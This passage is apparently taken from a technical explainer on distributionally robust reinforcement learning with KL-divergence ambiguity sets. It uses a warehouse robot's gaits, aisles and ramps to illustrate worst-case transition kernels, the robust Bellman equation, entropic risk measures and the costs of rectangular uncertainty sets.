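| 1 | 3.3 | 3.11 | 4.76 | 2.09 |
| 2.303 | 0 | 0 | 2.56 | −3.58 |

Both approximations can give values outside the possible range. In the last row, the formula with the extra term gives a negative value, although no outcome is worth less than 0.

The square-root formula also needs a smaller radius when the bad outcome is rarer. Suppose the slow gait has a nominal slip probability of one in ten thousand, as in one of the smoothed kernels above. At radius 0.1, the formula gives the adversary's damage as about 0.045, but the exact figure is about 0.23, five times as large. Rare, serious failures are a common reason for wanting a robust policy, and the formula is least reliable for them. It is still useful because it needs no search for $\lambda$, which is why Wang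 and Zhang (2026) build a learning algorithm on it in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*.

### Large radii

As the radius grows, the price falls and the worst distribution puts more and more probability on the worst outcome. Let $m$ be the lowest value in the nominal support and $\kappa$ the total nominal probability of next states with that value. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, $e^{-m/\lambda}$ is far larger than the other exponentials, so the dual is approximately

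$$m + \lambda\Big(\log\frac{1}{\kappa} - \delta\Big).$$

Hu and Hong prove that the best multiplier is zero, and the worst-case value is $m$, exactly when $\delta \ge \log(1/\kappa)$. If $\delta$ is smaller, raising the multiplier from zero improves the bound, so the best multiplier is positive. For the fast gait, $\kappa = 0.1$, so the threshold is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, as found earlier.

The radius at which the adversary can make the bad outcome certain depends on the transition. If an action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, the threshold is only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If a designer uses a radius of 1 everywhere, the adversary therefore makes the bad state certain in this case, and also raises the probability of a one-in-ten slip to 0.69 and that of a one-in-a-million accident to about 0.095.

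At $\log(1/p_{\min})$, where worst-path reinforcement learning begins, every state-action pair has reached its own threshold. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best robust value obtainable after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Wang and colleagues show that the robust Bellman equation then becomes

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\min_{s':\,P_0(s'|s,a)>0}\;\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

The nominal probabilities have dropped out, except for whether each one is positive, so a one-in-ten slip counts the same as a one-in-two slip.

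In the robot's full decision problem, fast walking is now worth 1, because the robot earns one reward and then falls. Slow walking is still worth 4, since it never slips in the nominal kernel. If the designer had given the slow gait a one-in-a-million chance of slipping, its threshold would be $\log 10^6 \approx 13.8$. Beyond that radius, the robot would fall after one step with either gait. Slow walking would then be worth 0.4, less than the 1 from fast walking, so the robot should walk fast again.

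### Computing the worst case by bisection

Below the threshold, the planner still has to find the price. The slope of the dual with respect to $\lambda$ is

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\Big(-\lambda\log Z_\lambda - \lambda\delta\Big) = D(P_\lambda\|P_0) - \delta.$$

If $P_\lambda$ is outside the ball, the slope is positive and $\lambda$ is too low, whereas $\lambda$ is too high if $P_\lambda$ is strictly inside. The divergence falls steadily as $\lambda$ rises, so the slope changes sign only once. Lam derived the same condition as an equation for $1/\lambda$.

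Bisection uses this sign to narrow down the price:

1. Start with an interval that contains the best price. Zero is a lower end, and $(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[V]-m)/\delta$ is an upper end, because beyond it the dual is below $m$.
2. Compute $P_\lambda$ and its divergence from $P_0$ at the midpoint.
3. Keep the upper half of the interval if the divergence exceeds $\delta$, and the lower half otherwise.
4. Repeat until the interval is short enough.

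For the fast gait at radius 0.1, the starting interval is 0 to 90. The first three midpoints, 45, 22.5 and 11.25, are too high, and the fourth, 5.6, is too low. After eight midpoints, the interval is 8.79 to 9.14. The dual is so flat near its maximum that any multiplier in this interval gives a worst-case value within 0.002 of the exact one.

The search over $\lambda$ can safely stop early because every $\lambda > 0$ gives a lower bound on the worst-case expected value. If the planner uses the dual value at the last $\lambda$ it tried, any error makes the estimate slightly too pessimistic. The program should subtract the lowest value from every $V(s')$ before taking exponentials and add it back afterwards. Otherwise a small $\lambda$ can make all the exponentials round to zero.

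Each test requires one pass over the next states. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that solving one adversary problem takes worst-case time of order $n\log(v_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, where $n$ is the number of states, $v_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the value function and $\varepsilon$ is the required accuracy. An ordinary Bellman update also needs one pass, so the robust update takes longer by the logarithmic factor. For a complete discounted problem, they find that robustness multiplies the computing time by a factor of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Mai and Jaillet replace $n$ with the number of states the robot can reach in one step, which is usually much smaller.

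Bisection works when a distribution has one KL limit, because there is only one Lagrange multiplier to find. If a designer imposes several limits on the same distribution, perhaps one for each of several data sets, each limit has its own multiplier and bisection no longer works. For this case, Mai and Jaillet use interior-point methods, general algorithms for convex problems, whose running time grows with the 7/2 power of the number of reachable states. For 100 reachable states, that is a factor of ten million, compared with 100 for bisection, ignoring constants and logarithms.

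### Risk measures

The formulas above also appear in the study of risk, where there is no adversary and no doubt about the probabilities. A risk measure replaces the average of an uncertain reward with a number that also reflects its spread. One example is the entropic risk measure,

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\lambda(V) = -\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big].$$

This is the dual with $\lambda$ held fixed and the $\lambda\delta$ term removed. For the fast gait at $\lambda = 8.8$, it is about 8.3. A person with this attitude to risk would accept a guaranteed 8.3 in place of a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise.

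Fixing the radius and optimising over the price gives the entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR, which Ahmadi-Javid introduced in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* in 2012. Its definition uses a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(V) = \sup_{\lambda>0}\big\{\mathrm{ERM}_\lambda(V) + \lambda\log\alpha\big\}.$$

With $\alpha = e^{-\delta}$, this is exactly the dual for a ball of radius $\delta$. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) uses the equivalence to recast how cautious an agent should be as how large its ambiguity set should be. Level $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary mean, and levels near 0 give the worst outcome. Some papers reverse the scale, such as *RASR* (2022), where level 0 is the mean.

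EVaR is stricter than the better-known conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. The CVaR adversary may multiply any probability by at most $1/\alpha$. When $1/\alpha = e^\delta$, this cap keeps the average log-ratio at or below $\delta$, so the KL ball contains every distribution available to the CVaR adversary, as well as others that are not. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to $\alpha \approx 0.905$, at which the CVaR adversary can raise the slip probability only from 0.1 to 0.11. CVaR is then 8.89, while EVaR is 7.43.

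The levels commonly used in risk management correspond to very large balls. In Hu and Hong's conversions, a level of 0.05 matches a radius of about 3.0, and a radius of 0.5 matches a level of about 0.61. At a radius of 3, the fast gait falls on every step in the worst case. The level is also different from statistical confidence. Setting $\alpha = 0.05$ does not mean that the ball contains the deployment kernel with 95 per cent probability, because the definition of EVaR does not refer to how that kernel arises.

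### A fixed price instead of a fixed radius

The designer could also fix $\lambda$ and let the adversary choose any distribution, paying for divergence as it goes:

$$\min_P\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[V] + \lambda D(P\|P_0)\big\} = \mathrm{ERM}_\lambda(V).$$

The economists Hansen and Sargent used a penalty of this kind in robust control. According to Hu and Hong, they let an adversary distort the random shocks in a control problem and penalised the distortion. For a single state-action pair below the threshold, limiting the radius and penalising the distortion can produce the same worst distribution. For example, a radius of 0.1 and a penalty weight of 8.8 each raise the fast gait's slip probability to 0.257.

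The fixed radius and the fixed penalty give different results when the values change. Suppose being upright were worth only 1 instead of 10, with being fallen still worth 0. The fixed radius would give the same slip probability of 0.257, because the ball does not depend on the values. With the penalty coefficient fixed at 8.8, the adversary would raise the slip probability only to 0.111, because a fall now lowers the value too little to offset a larger penalty. The penalty form is therefore most pessimistic about transitions whose outcomes differ greatly in value, while a fixed radius is pessimistic about all transitions whose outcomes differ in value.

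This also makes the penalty form sensitive to the units of reward. If the designer multiplied all rewards by ten without changing $\lambda$, the worst-case slip probability would rise from 0.257 to 0.9999. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) lists this dependence on scale among the drawbacks of the entropic risk measure, along with the difficulty of interpreting its parameter. EVaR, like the worst-case value over a KL ball, scales in proportion to the rewards.

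The same paper also points out that, among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the reward, only the entropic risk measure has the tower property. The advantage of this property is that evaluating an uncertain total in stages gives the same result as evaluating it all at once. EVaR lacks it, so applying EVaR with a fixed radius at every step generally gives a different result from applying it once to the total return.

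The guarantees differ as well. A fixed radius guarantees at least 7.43 for every distribution in the ball and gives no figure for the rest. Rearranging the penalty formula gives a bound for any distribution at all:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[V] \ge \mathrm{ERM}_\lambda(V) - \lambda D(P\|P_0).$$

At $\lambda = 8.8$, the bound guarantees an expected value of at least 7.9 on a floor with a slip probability of 0.2, where the true value is 8, and at least 3.8 when the slip probability is 0.5, where the true value is 5. The bound weakens gradually as the floor gets worse, but it gives no useful guarantee for the missing drain because the divergence there is infinite.

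The fixed-radius and penalty forms also differ when ambiguity is small. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) finds that the worst-case loss grows with the square root of a hard radius, but linearly in the ambiguity parameter of the penalty form, which here is $1/\lambda$. This matches the expansion above, where a small fixed radius subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, while a large fixed $\lambda$ subtracts a multiple of the variance. A designer who can state how far the deployment floor may differ from the training floor has a reason to fix the radius. Without such an estimate, fixing $\lambda$ makes the computation simpler because it removes the search for $\lambda$, but the designer must choose $\lambda$ in units of reward and change it whenever those units change.

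## Why each state-action pair gets its own ball

The dual gives the worst next-state distribution for one state-action pair when the values of the next states are known, but those values depend on what the adversary does at other pairs. Planning stays easy only if finding the worst case at each pair separately also gives the worst kernel overall. The usual ambiguity set makes this possible by giving every state-action pair its own ball.

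### A product of balls or a shared budget

In symbols, the set of all combinations of one distribution from each ball is a product:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{(s,a)} \mathcal{B}_\delta(s,a).$$

The name for this product structure is (s,a)-rectangularity. The alternative is a single KL budget for the whole kernel:

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{shared}} = \Big\{P : \sum_{(s,a)} D\big(P(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,P_0(\cdot|s,a)\big) \le \delta\Big\}.$$

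This set is not a product, because any divergence that the adversary uses at one pair is no longer available at another.

The example with two gaits doesn't show the difference, because only the fast gait ever slips in training, which leaves the adversary only one state-action pair to change. Suppose instead that the warehouse has two aisles, A and B, with separate floors. The robot starts in each aisle with probability one half and takes a single fast step. It gets a reward of 10 if it stays upright and 0 if it falls. The nominal slip probability is 0.1 in both aisles.

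If each aisle has its own ball of radius 0.1, the adversary raises both slip probabilities to 0.257, and the expected value is 7.43. This kernel has a total divergence of 0.2, so a shared budget of 0.1 rules it out. With the shared budget, the adversary does best by using 0.05 nats in each aisle, which raises both slip probabilities to about 0.207 and gives an expected value of 7.93.

On a graph with one slip probability on each axis, the product set is a square, which is why such sets are called "rectangular". The shared set is a rounded region inside the square that leaves out the corners, and the worst kernel for the product set is one of those corners.

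With a shared budget, the worst kernel also depends on where the robot starts. If it always starts in aisle A, the adversary uses the whole budget there. Grand-Clément gives an example in which this kind of conflict between starts means that no policy is optimal for every starting distribution. With a separate ball for each state-action pair, the same kernel is worst for every start.

Shared budgets arise naturally from data. In the likelihood model of Nilim and El Ghaoui, an experiment gives one bound on the log-likelihood of a whole transition matrix, so all states share one budget. To obtain a set for a single state, they let every other state keep its best-fitting distribution, which leaves the entire budget for that state. The product of these sets over all states is larger than the region defined by the original bound.

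### The robust Bellman equation

Take a policy $\pi$ and a starting state $s$. After the first action, the adversary has two things to choose: the distribution $P$ of the next state, and everything it will do later. Write $W(s', \ell)$ for the discounted reward from state $s'$ onwards when $\ell$ stands for the later choices. The adversary then minimises

$$\sum_{s'} P(s')\,W(s',\ell)$$

over both $P$ and $\ell$. In a product set, every $P$ in the ball can go with every $\ell$. The adversary can also choose separately in each later state, so a single $\ell$ makes $W(s',\ell)$ as low as possible for all $s'$ at once. Because probabilities are never negative, the lowest sum comes from first minimising each $W(s',\ell)$ and then choosing $P$. The minimum of $W(s',\ell)$ is the robust value of $s'$, so

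$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P\in\mathcal{B}_\delta(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

For the best policy, a maximum over actions again replaces the average:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P\in\mathcal{B}_\delta(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

This is the robust Bellman equation. It differs from the ordinary one only in the inner minimum, which the planner computes by the one-variable search described above.

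In the two-aisle example, the recursion gives only a lower bound on the robust value when the aisles share a budget. Taken separately, aisles A and B each have a worst value of 7.43, so the recursion averages them to get 7.43. The true worst case is 7.93, because no kernel in the shared set is worst for both aisles. This difference is why Iyengar thought the equation needed the justification he gave it.

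### Solving the equation by iteration

Let $T$ be the operation that takes a guess $V$ and returns the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation. Robust value iteration applies $T$ repeatedly. To see that this converges, take two guesses $U$ and $V$, and let $\|U-V\|$ be the largest difference between them in any state. For every distribution $P$,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s')\,U(s') \le \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s') + \|U-V\|.$$

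Since this holds for every $P$ in the ball, it also holds for the minimum on each side. Multiplying by $\gamma$, adding the reward and taking the maximum over actions gives $TU(s) \le TV(s) + \gamma\|U-V\|$ in every state. Exchanging $U$ and $V$ gives the reverse inequality, so

$$\|TU - TV\| \le \gamma\,\|U-V\|.$$

An operation with this property is a $\gamma$-contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any starting guess. The proof uses nothing specific to KL divergence and does not require the sets to be convex.

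A robot that always walks fast is equivalent to a machine that earns 1 per step while it runs and breaks for good with probability 0.1 at each step. The value of the broken state is 0. As long as the running state is worth more than that, the worst break probability at radius 0.1 is 0.257, because the worst distribution does not change when all values grow in proportion. Each pass therefore replaces $V$ with $1 + 0.9 \times 0.743\,V$. The ordinary update is $1 + 0.9 \times 0.9\,V$. Starting from zero, the two iterations give:

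| Pass | Nominal value | Robust value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 3.43 | 2.62 |
| 10 | 4.62 | 2.97 |
| 20 | 5.19 | 3.02 |
| Limit | 5.26 | 3.02 |

The robust column settles sooner because the machine has a shorter expected life in the worst case, so distant rewards matter less.

Suppose the robot can now choose between its two gaits. The slow gait never slips in training, so its update is $0.4 + 0.9\,V$ with or without robustness. The fast gait gives the higher value in the first five passes. In the sixth, the slow gait is higher, at 2.754 to 2.749, and it stays higher as the values climb towards 4. The sixth pass gives the value of a task that lasts six steps. A robust robot should therefore walk slowly if it has six or more steps left, and fast if it has fewer, because a fall near the end loses little future reward.

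The planner can also use the contraction to decide when to stop. If the last pass changed no value by more than $c$, the remaining error is at most $c\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is $9c$ for $\gamma = 0.9$. Errors in the inner minimisation accumulate similarly. If each worst-case expectation is off by at most $e$, the final values are off by at most $e\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the bisection error of 0.002 accepted earlier could grow to 0.018.

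Iyengar timed standard and robust value iteration on random problems with ten actions and a discount factor of 0.9, using a quadratic approximation to the KL ball. With 500 states, both needed a little over 150 passes, and the robust version took almost twice as long. With 2,000 states, the number of passes was about the same, but the robust version took nearly five times as long. Iyengar called the results preliminary and his code unoptimised.

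### Why a fixed choice of action is enough

The fixed point $V^*$ gives a policy that chooses a maximizing action $a^*(s)$ in each state, and a kernel $P^*$ that uses the worst distribution for $V^*$ at each state-action pair. Together they show that $V^*$ is the best robust value any policy can achieve.

Suppose first that the robot follows $a^*$. Whatever distribution $P$ the adversary takes from the ball at $(s, a^*(s))$,

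$$r(s,a^*(s)) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V^*(s') \ge V^*(s).$$

Applying this inequality again to each $V^*(s')$ and continuing for $n$ steps shows that the expected reward over those steps plus $\gamma^n$ times the expected final value is at least $V^*(s)$. The final term vanishes as $n$ grows, so the policy's expected return is at least $V^*(s)$, even if the adversary uses a different kernel at every step.

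Now suppose that the adversary fixes $P^*$ for good. For every action $a$,

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P^*(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s') \le V^*(s).$$

The same argument shows that no policy can achieve a value above $V^*(s)$ against $P^*$, even if its choices are random, change over time or depend on the full history.

So the robot loses nothing by using a stationary deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Randomising does not help because the adversary has a separate worst case for each action, and an average of the resulting values cannot exceed the largest. The argument needs the product structure only to ensure that $P^*$, which combines the worst distributions of all the pairs, belongs to the ambiguity set. In the two-aisle example, $P^*$ is the corner of the square that the shared budget cuts off.

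The robot's worst-case value is also the same whichever side moves first. If the adversary had to announce its kernel before the robot chose a policy, it could announce $P^*$ and hold the robot to the same value. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that the order makes no difference in finite tasks either, even when the two sides take turns at each step.

### Whether the kernel may change over time

Nilim and El Ghaoui distinguish stationary uncertainty, where the adversary chooses one kernel at the start and keeps it, from time-varying uncertainty, where it may choose a new kernel from the set at every step. They preferred the stationary model because it is much easier to build a confidence region when all the data come from one kernel. But in finite tasks the stationary problem seemed hard to solve, while the time-varying one had a simple recursion. They therefore built the sets assuming a stationary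 kernel and planned assuming a time-varying one.

In an infinite-horizon discounted problem, this mismatch does not affect the robust value. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that all four combinations of a stationary or time-varying policy with a stationary or time-varying adversary have the same optimal value. As argued above, the policy $a^*$ guarantees at least $V^*$ even if the adversary keeps changing the kernel, and no policy can achieve more than $V^*$ under the fixed kernel $P^*$.

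The two adversaries can differ in a task with a fixed end. Suppose a fast step sometimes takes the robot past a charging point, where it earns nothing for a few steps but can then work faster. This detour is useful early on and harmful near the end. A time-varying adversary can make it rarer at first and more common later, which a single kernel cannot do. In an endless task, each state has the same value at all times, so the adversary gains nothing by changing.

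Nilim and El Ghaoui show that the gap shrinks geometrically as the task gets longer. With rewards between 0 and 1, stopping after $N$ steps changes any value by at most $\gamma^N/(1-\gamma)$, so the gap is no larger than this. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $N = 50$, the bound is about 0.05.

Iyengar also proved that the worst-case value of any stationary policy, even a suboptimal one, is the same whether or not the adversary can change the kernel. He still thought it mattered how quickly conditions change. On a road network, a driver takes so long to return to the same junction that the traffic may well be different, so it is reasonable to let the adversary choose again. But in a data network, a packet can return to a node before anything has changed.

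Iyengar also remarked that a stationary policy is not optimal against an adversary that must keep one kernel, and that the decision maker should use a policy that learns. For the robust value, this conflicts with the result above, because learning does not help against $P^*$. Learning can help when the real kernel is fixed and milder than $P^*$. A robot that could observe slips without being disabled might discover that its floor is no worse than the training floor and switch to the fast gait. It would then collect more reward on that floor, but its worst-case guarantee would not improve.

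### What the policy and the adversary can know

*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* extends the comparison to policies and adversaries with memory. Wang and colleagues let each side use the full history, the current state and time, or the current state alone. For each of the nine combinations, they ask whether the solution of the robust Bellman equation equals the max-min value.

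They repeat the exercise for s-rectangular sets, which are products over states only, so that the adversary's choices for different actions in one state may be linked. The results are:

| Ambiguity set | Actions allowed | Combinations that work | Where the equation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | Random or deterministic | 9 of 9 | Nowhere |
| s-rectangular, convex | Random | 9 of 9 | Nowhere |
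| s-rectangular, not convex | Random | 7 of 9 | The adversary must keep one kernel, and the policy can use time or history |
| s-rectangular, convex or not | Deterministic only | 6 of 9 | The policy can use more information than the adversary |

According to Wang and colleagues, the failures occur when the policy can learn something about the adversary and use it later. Grand-Clément shows this with almost the same example, which amounts to a choice between two doors. One door leads to a room where the robot earns 1 and the other to an empty room, and the robot returns to the start after each visit. The adversary chooses which door leads to the reward only once, and the choice is permanent.

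At $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that picks a door at random every time has a value of 2.37, which is also the solution of the robust Bellman equation. A robot that picks at random once, sees what is behind the door and then always uses the good one has a value of 4.29. The equation's solution is lower because it is computed as if the adversary could swap the rooms again at every visit.

If the adversary could instead choose a separate distribution for each door, it would make both doors lead to the empty room. The robot would earn nothing and have nothing to learn. This is the (s,a)-rectangular case, and the equation correctly gives 0.

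Making the linked set convex also removes the advantage of learning, but the resulting value is different. The adversary can then mix its two kernels equally, so that each door leads to the good room half the time. The robot learns nothing useful from past visits, and the best value it can achieve is 2.37. KL balls are convex, but the Bellman equation would hold even if they were not, because each state-action pair has its own ball.

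### Choosing in advance or step by step

*Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) distinguishes two formulations of the problem. In the static formulation, the adversary commits to its kernels in advance, though they may differ from stage to stage, and the policy's score is its expected result under the worst of them. In the game formulation, the adversary chooses a kernel at each stage after seeing the current state and the history, at the same time as the policy chooses an action.

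The two-aisle example has a different value in each formulation when the budget is shared. An adversary that commits in advance must account for both possible starts, so it splits the budget, and the robot's expected value is 7.93. In the game, the adversary sees which aisle the robot is in and uses all 0.1 nats there, so the value is 7.43, the same as with separate balls.

Li and Shapiro show that the game has a step-by-step recursion even for some sets that are not rectangular. In the example, once the adversary knows where the robot is, only the distribution for the current aisle matters, so the limit on the other aisle has no effect. They also give a condition under which the game and the static formulation have the same value, and verify it for all the main kinds of rectangular set. A designer can therefore use either formulation for (s,a)-rectangular KL balls, but with a shared budget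 has to choose the one that fits the deployment. If the floors of both aisles are laid before the robot arrives, they don't depend on where it starts, so the static formulation is the natural one.

### What happens without a product

In the static formulation with a general ambiguity set, computing the worst-case return of even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Grand-Clément proves this by turning a well-known puzzle into a problem of this kind, adapting a proof by Joel Goh and co-authors.

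The puzzle is to decide whether a traveller can follow one-way roads to visit each of the $n$ towns on a map exactly once and return home. In the corresponding decision process, the towns are the states and there is only one action. The traveller earns 1 at home and 0 elsewhere. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, and these probabilities must sum to 1 over the roads leaving each town and also over the roads entering it.

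The adversary tries to keep the traveller away from home. The rule about arrivals prevents loops that never return home, and it implies that the average time between visits home is at most $n$ steps. The return is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, which is about 1.54 for ten towns and $\gamma = 0.9$. The adversary can reach this bound only if the traveller always returns after exactly $n$ steps, which requires the map to have a complete tour. Computing the worst-case return would therefore solve the puzzle.

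The rule about arrivals makes the problem hard because it links the distributions of different towns. Without it, each town would have its own set of allowed distributions, and the robust Bellman recursion would find the worst case quickly.

The result does not mean that every linked set is hard. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that reductions of this kind need large ambiguity sets with many constraints. It studies sets with a single global limit on an $L_p$ norm, a standard measure of the size of a change, and compares a small limit to a knapsack problem with a small budget, which is much easier. A shared KL budget is also a single global limit, so it may be easier to handle than the general case, but the comparison is informal and does not cover KL divergence.

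The best policy can also be impractical to store because, as the two doors show, its choices may depend on earlier states and actions. Grand-Clément notes that a policy can get as close as desired to the optimum by using this history for a limited number of steps and then acting on the current state alone. But at $\gamma = 0.9$, with rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 this way takes 44 steps. Even with two states and two actions, there are more than $10^{26}$ possible histories of that length.

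### Consistent choice over time

Iyengar took the term "rectangularity" and the structure it describes from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, who studied how people who consider several probability distributions possible could make consistent decisions over time. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats this link to dynamic consistency as the broader meaning of rectangularity. Dynamic consistency means that a plan that looks best now will still look best when it is time to carry it out.

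Iyengar repeats an example based on Daniel Ellsberg's urn. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, first says whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. Suppose a cautious person must choose between a bet that pays 1 if the ball is blue or green and a bet that pays 1 if it is red or green.

Before the first announcement, blue-or-green has a probability of exactly 2/3, while red-or-green could be as low as 1/3 if there are no green balls, so the cautious person chooses blue-or-green. If they then learn that the ball is not green, the probability of blue could be 0, if there are no blue balls, while the probability of red is at least 1/3, so they now prefer red-or-green. If the ball is green, both bets pay, so the person can foresee that they will never want to stick to their original choice.

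A rectangular set removes the reversal by letting the adversary choose the contents of the urn again at each stage. The adversary can first make all 60 uncertain balls blue, so that the ball is certainly not green, and then make them all green, so that a ball that is not green must be red. The bet on blue-or-green now has a worst-case probability of 0, while the bet on red-or-green still has 1/3, so the person prefers red-or-green from the start.

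The choice is now consistent, but it relies on probabilities the urn cannot have. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3, yet the rectangular set allows anything from 1/9 to 1. Iyengar concluded that rectangularity is not always appropriate, but he thought it often suits problems with a fixed end, because the sources of ambiguity in different periods are typically independent. In the urn example they are dependent, because the same 90 balls determine the probabilities at both stages.

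## What the separation costs and what can replace it

A product of KL balls allows every transition to be at its worst at the same time. Real shifts often have a single cause, such as a worn floor or a heavy load, that changes many transitions together and may never produce the combination the adversary picks. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) gives a medical example in which the states are a patient's health conditions, the actions are treatments, and the patient's genetics affect how the disease progresses from every condition. Errors in the transition probabilities should therefore be related, but the product set treats them as unrelated.

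### One load, two ramps

Suppose a delivery takes the robot up one ramp and down another, and succeeds only if the robot slips on neither. The slip probability is 0.1 on each ramp in training, so the delivery succeeds with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The only thing that changes at deployment is how the load sits. A load placed further forward raises the slip probability on the way down by some amount $x$ and lowers it on the way up by the same amount, with $x$ anywhere between $-0.064$ and $0.064$. The probability of success is then

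$$(0.9 - x)(0.9 + x) = 0.81 - x^2,$$

which never falls below about 0.806.

The KL ball at each ramp needs a radius of about 0.03 to cover these shifts, because lowering the slip probability to 0.036 gives a divergence of 0.029. That ball also contains slip probabilities up to 0.181, and the product set allows this value on both ramps at once. The worst case over the product set is therefore $(1 - 0.181)^2 \approx 0.671$.

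Most of the difference between 0.806 and 0.671 comes from the impossible combination. If both ramps had a slip probability of 0.164, the highest the load can cause on either, the robot would succeed with probability 0.699. The remaining 0.028 arises because the ball includes slip probabilities above 0.164.

The separation makes the product set much too cautious when the worst cases at different pairs conflict. A common cause need not create such a conflict. On a route with two downward ramps, a forward load makes both more slippery, so the real worst case is 0.699 and 0.671 is only a little too low.

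Using separate balls also increases the loss when the pairs share a limited budget. For small radii, the loss at one pair is roughly proportional to the square root of its radius. If $n$ equally important pairs each have a ball of radius $\delta$, the total loss is $n$ times the loss at one pair. If they share $\delta$, each gets $\delta/n$, and the total is only about $\sqrt{n}$ times the loss at one pair with radius $\delta$. Separate balls therefore multiply the loss by about $\sqrt{n}$. In the earlier example with two aisles, the loss was 1.57 with separate balls and 1.07 with the shared budget, a ratio of 1.47, close to $\sqrt{2}$. With a hundred pairs, the ratio would be about ten.

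Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, object to rectangular sets by comparing volumes. A sphere fills 79 per cent of the square around it in two dimensions but only 0.25 per cent of the cube in ten, so most of a high-dimensional rectangular set lies near its corners. They argue that these corners are very unlikely, because every transition would have to change a lot at once. The volume comparison exaggerates the loss, which grows with $\sqrt{n}$ and not exponentially. The argument about likelihood also assumes that the transitions change more or less independently, but a badly worn floor makes every step more slippery at once, which corresponds to a corner of the set.

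### Valid bounds and wrong rankings

The usual reply is that the robust value is still a lower bound if the product set contains the deployment kernel, even if the set also contains many impossible kernels. The same holds for sets built from data. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, in a 2010 working paper also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, start from a region that contains the unknown parameters with probability $1-\beta$. They obtain a policy that reaches its worst-case value with at least that confidence. Enlarging the region to a product set cannot lower that confidence.

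But a planner uses robust values to choose between policies as well as to certify them. Suppose the robot could take a lift instead of the ramps, and the lift is known to work 75 per cent of the time. The next table compares three routes.

| Route | Nominal success | Worst case over load positions | Worst case over the product set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ramp up, one down | 0.81 | 0.806 | 0.671 |
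| Two ramps down | 0.81 | 0.699 | 0.671 |
| Lift | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Under the product set, the lift ranks above both ramp routes. This is correct for the route with two downward ramps but wrong for the mixed route, wherever the load is, because even in its worst case the mixed route succeeds more often than the lift. The bounds in the last column are all valid, but the ranking changes because some are looser than others.

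Changing the radius does not help. The product set treats each ramp route as two independent slips with nominal probability 0.1, so it gives both routes the same value at any radius. A radius of 0.00003 would give the mixed route its correct value of 0.806, but it would also give 0.806 to the route with two downward ramps, whose true worst case is 0.699.

The planner loses at most the amount by which the bound understates the best policy's true worst case, which is 0.135 here. This limit holds because the chosen policy's true worst case is at least as high as its bound, and its bound is at least as high as any other policy's. The actual loss is $0.806 - 0.75 = 0.056$. More generally, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) explain in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that value iteration on a linked set solves the problem for a larger, s-rectangular set,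 and that the resulting policy can be too conservative and perform poorly on new data.

### Sharing a budget between actions

An s-rectangular KL set keeps the states separate but gives all the actions in one state a common budget $\kappa$:

$$\sum_a D\big(P(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,P_0(\cdot|s,a)\big) \le \kappa.$$

The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* explains that with an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary can see the action before choosing the transition probabilities, whereas with an s-rectangular set, it must commit to probabilities for all the actions before seeing which one is taken.

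This can make randomising worthwhile. Suppose the robot can pass a pillar on the left or the right. On either side it slips and falls with probability 0.1, and staying upright is worth 10 and falling 0. If the robot always goes left, the adversary uses its whole budget of 0.1 on the left side, and the expected value is 7.43. If the robot tosses a coin, the adversary has to split the budget, as it did between the two aisles, and the expected value is 7.93. With a separate ball of radius 0.1 for each side, the value would be 7.43 whatever the robot did.

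The coin toss helps if the floor is laid before the robot arrives, but not if somebody can see which way the robot is going and spill water there. On any particular floor, the coin toss is no better than always choosing the better of the two sides. Grand-Clément adds that randomised policies are hard to explain in some applications, such as medicine, where a random number would decide a patient's treatment.

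*Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Si, 2025) uses stock control to argue for linking the adversary's choices across actions. Each day a shop decides how much to order, and demand is uncertain but does not depend on the order. An (s,a)-rectangular adversary has too much power here because it can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one. A shared KL budget only partly fixes this, because the adversary can still choose different demand distributions for different orders if their total divergence stays within the budget. To rule this out, the ambiguity set would have to require the same demand distribution for every order.

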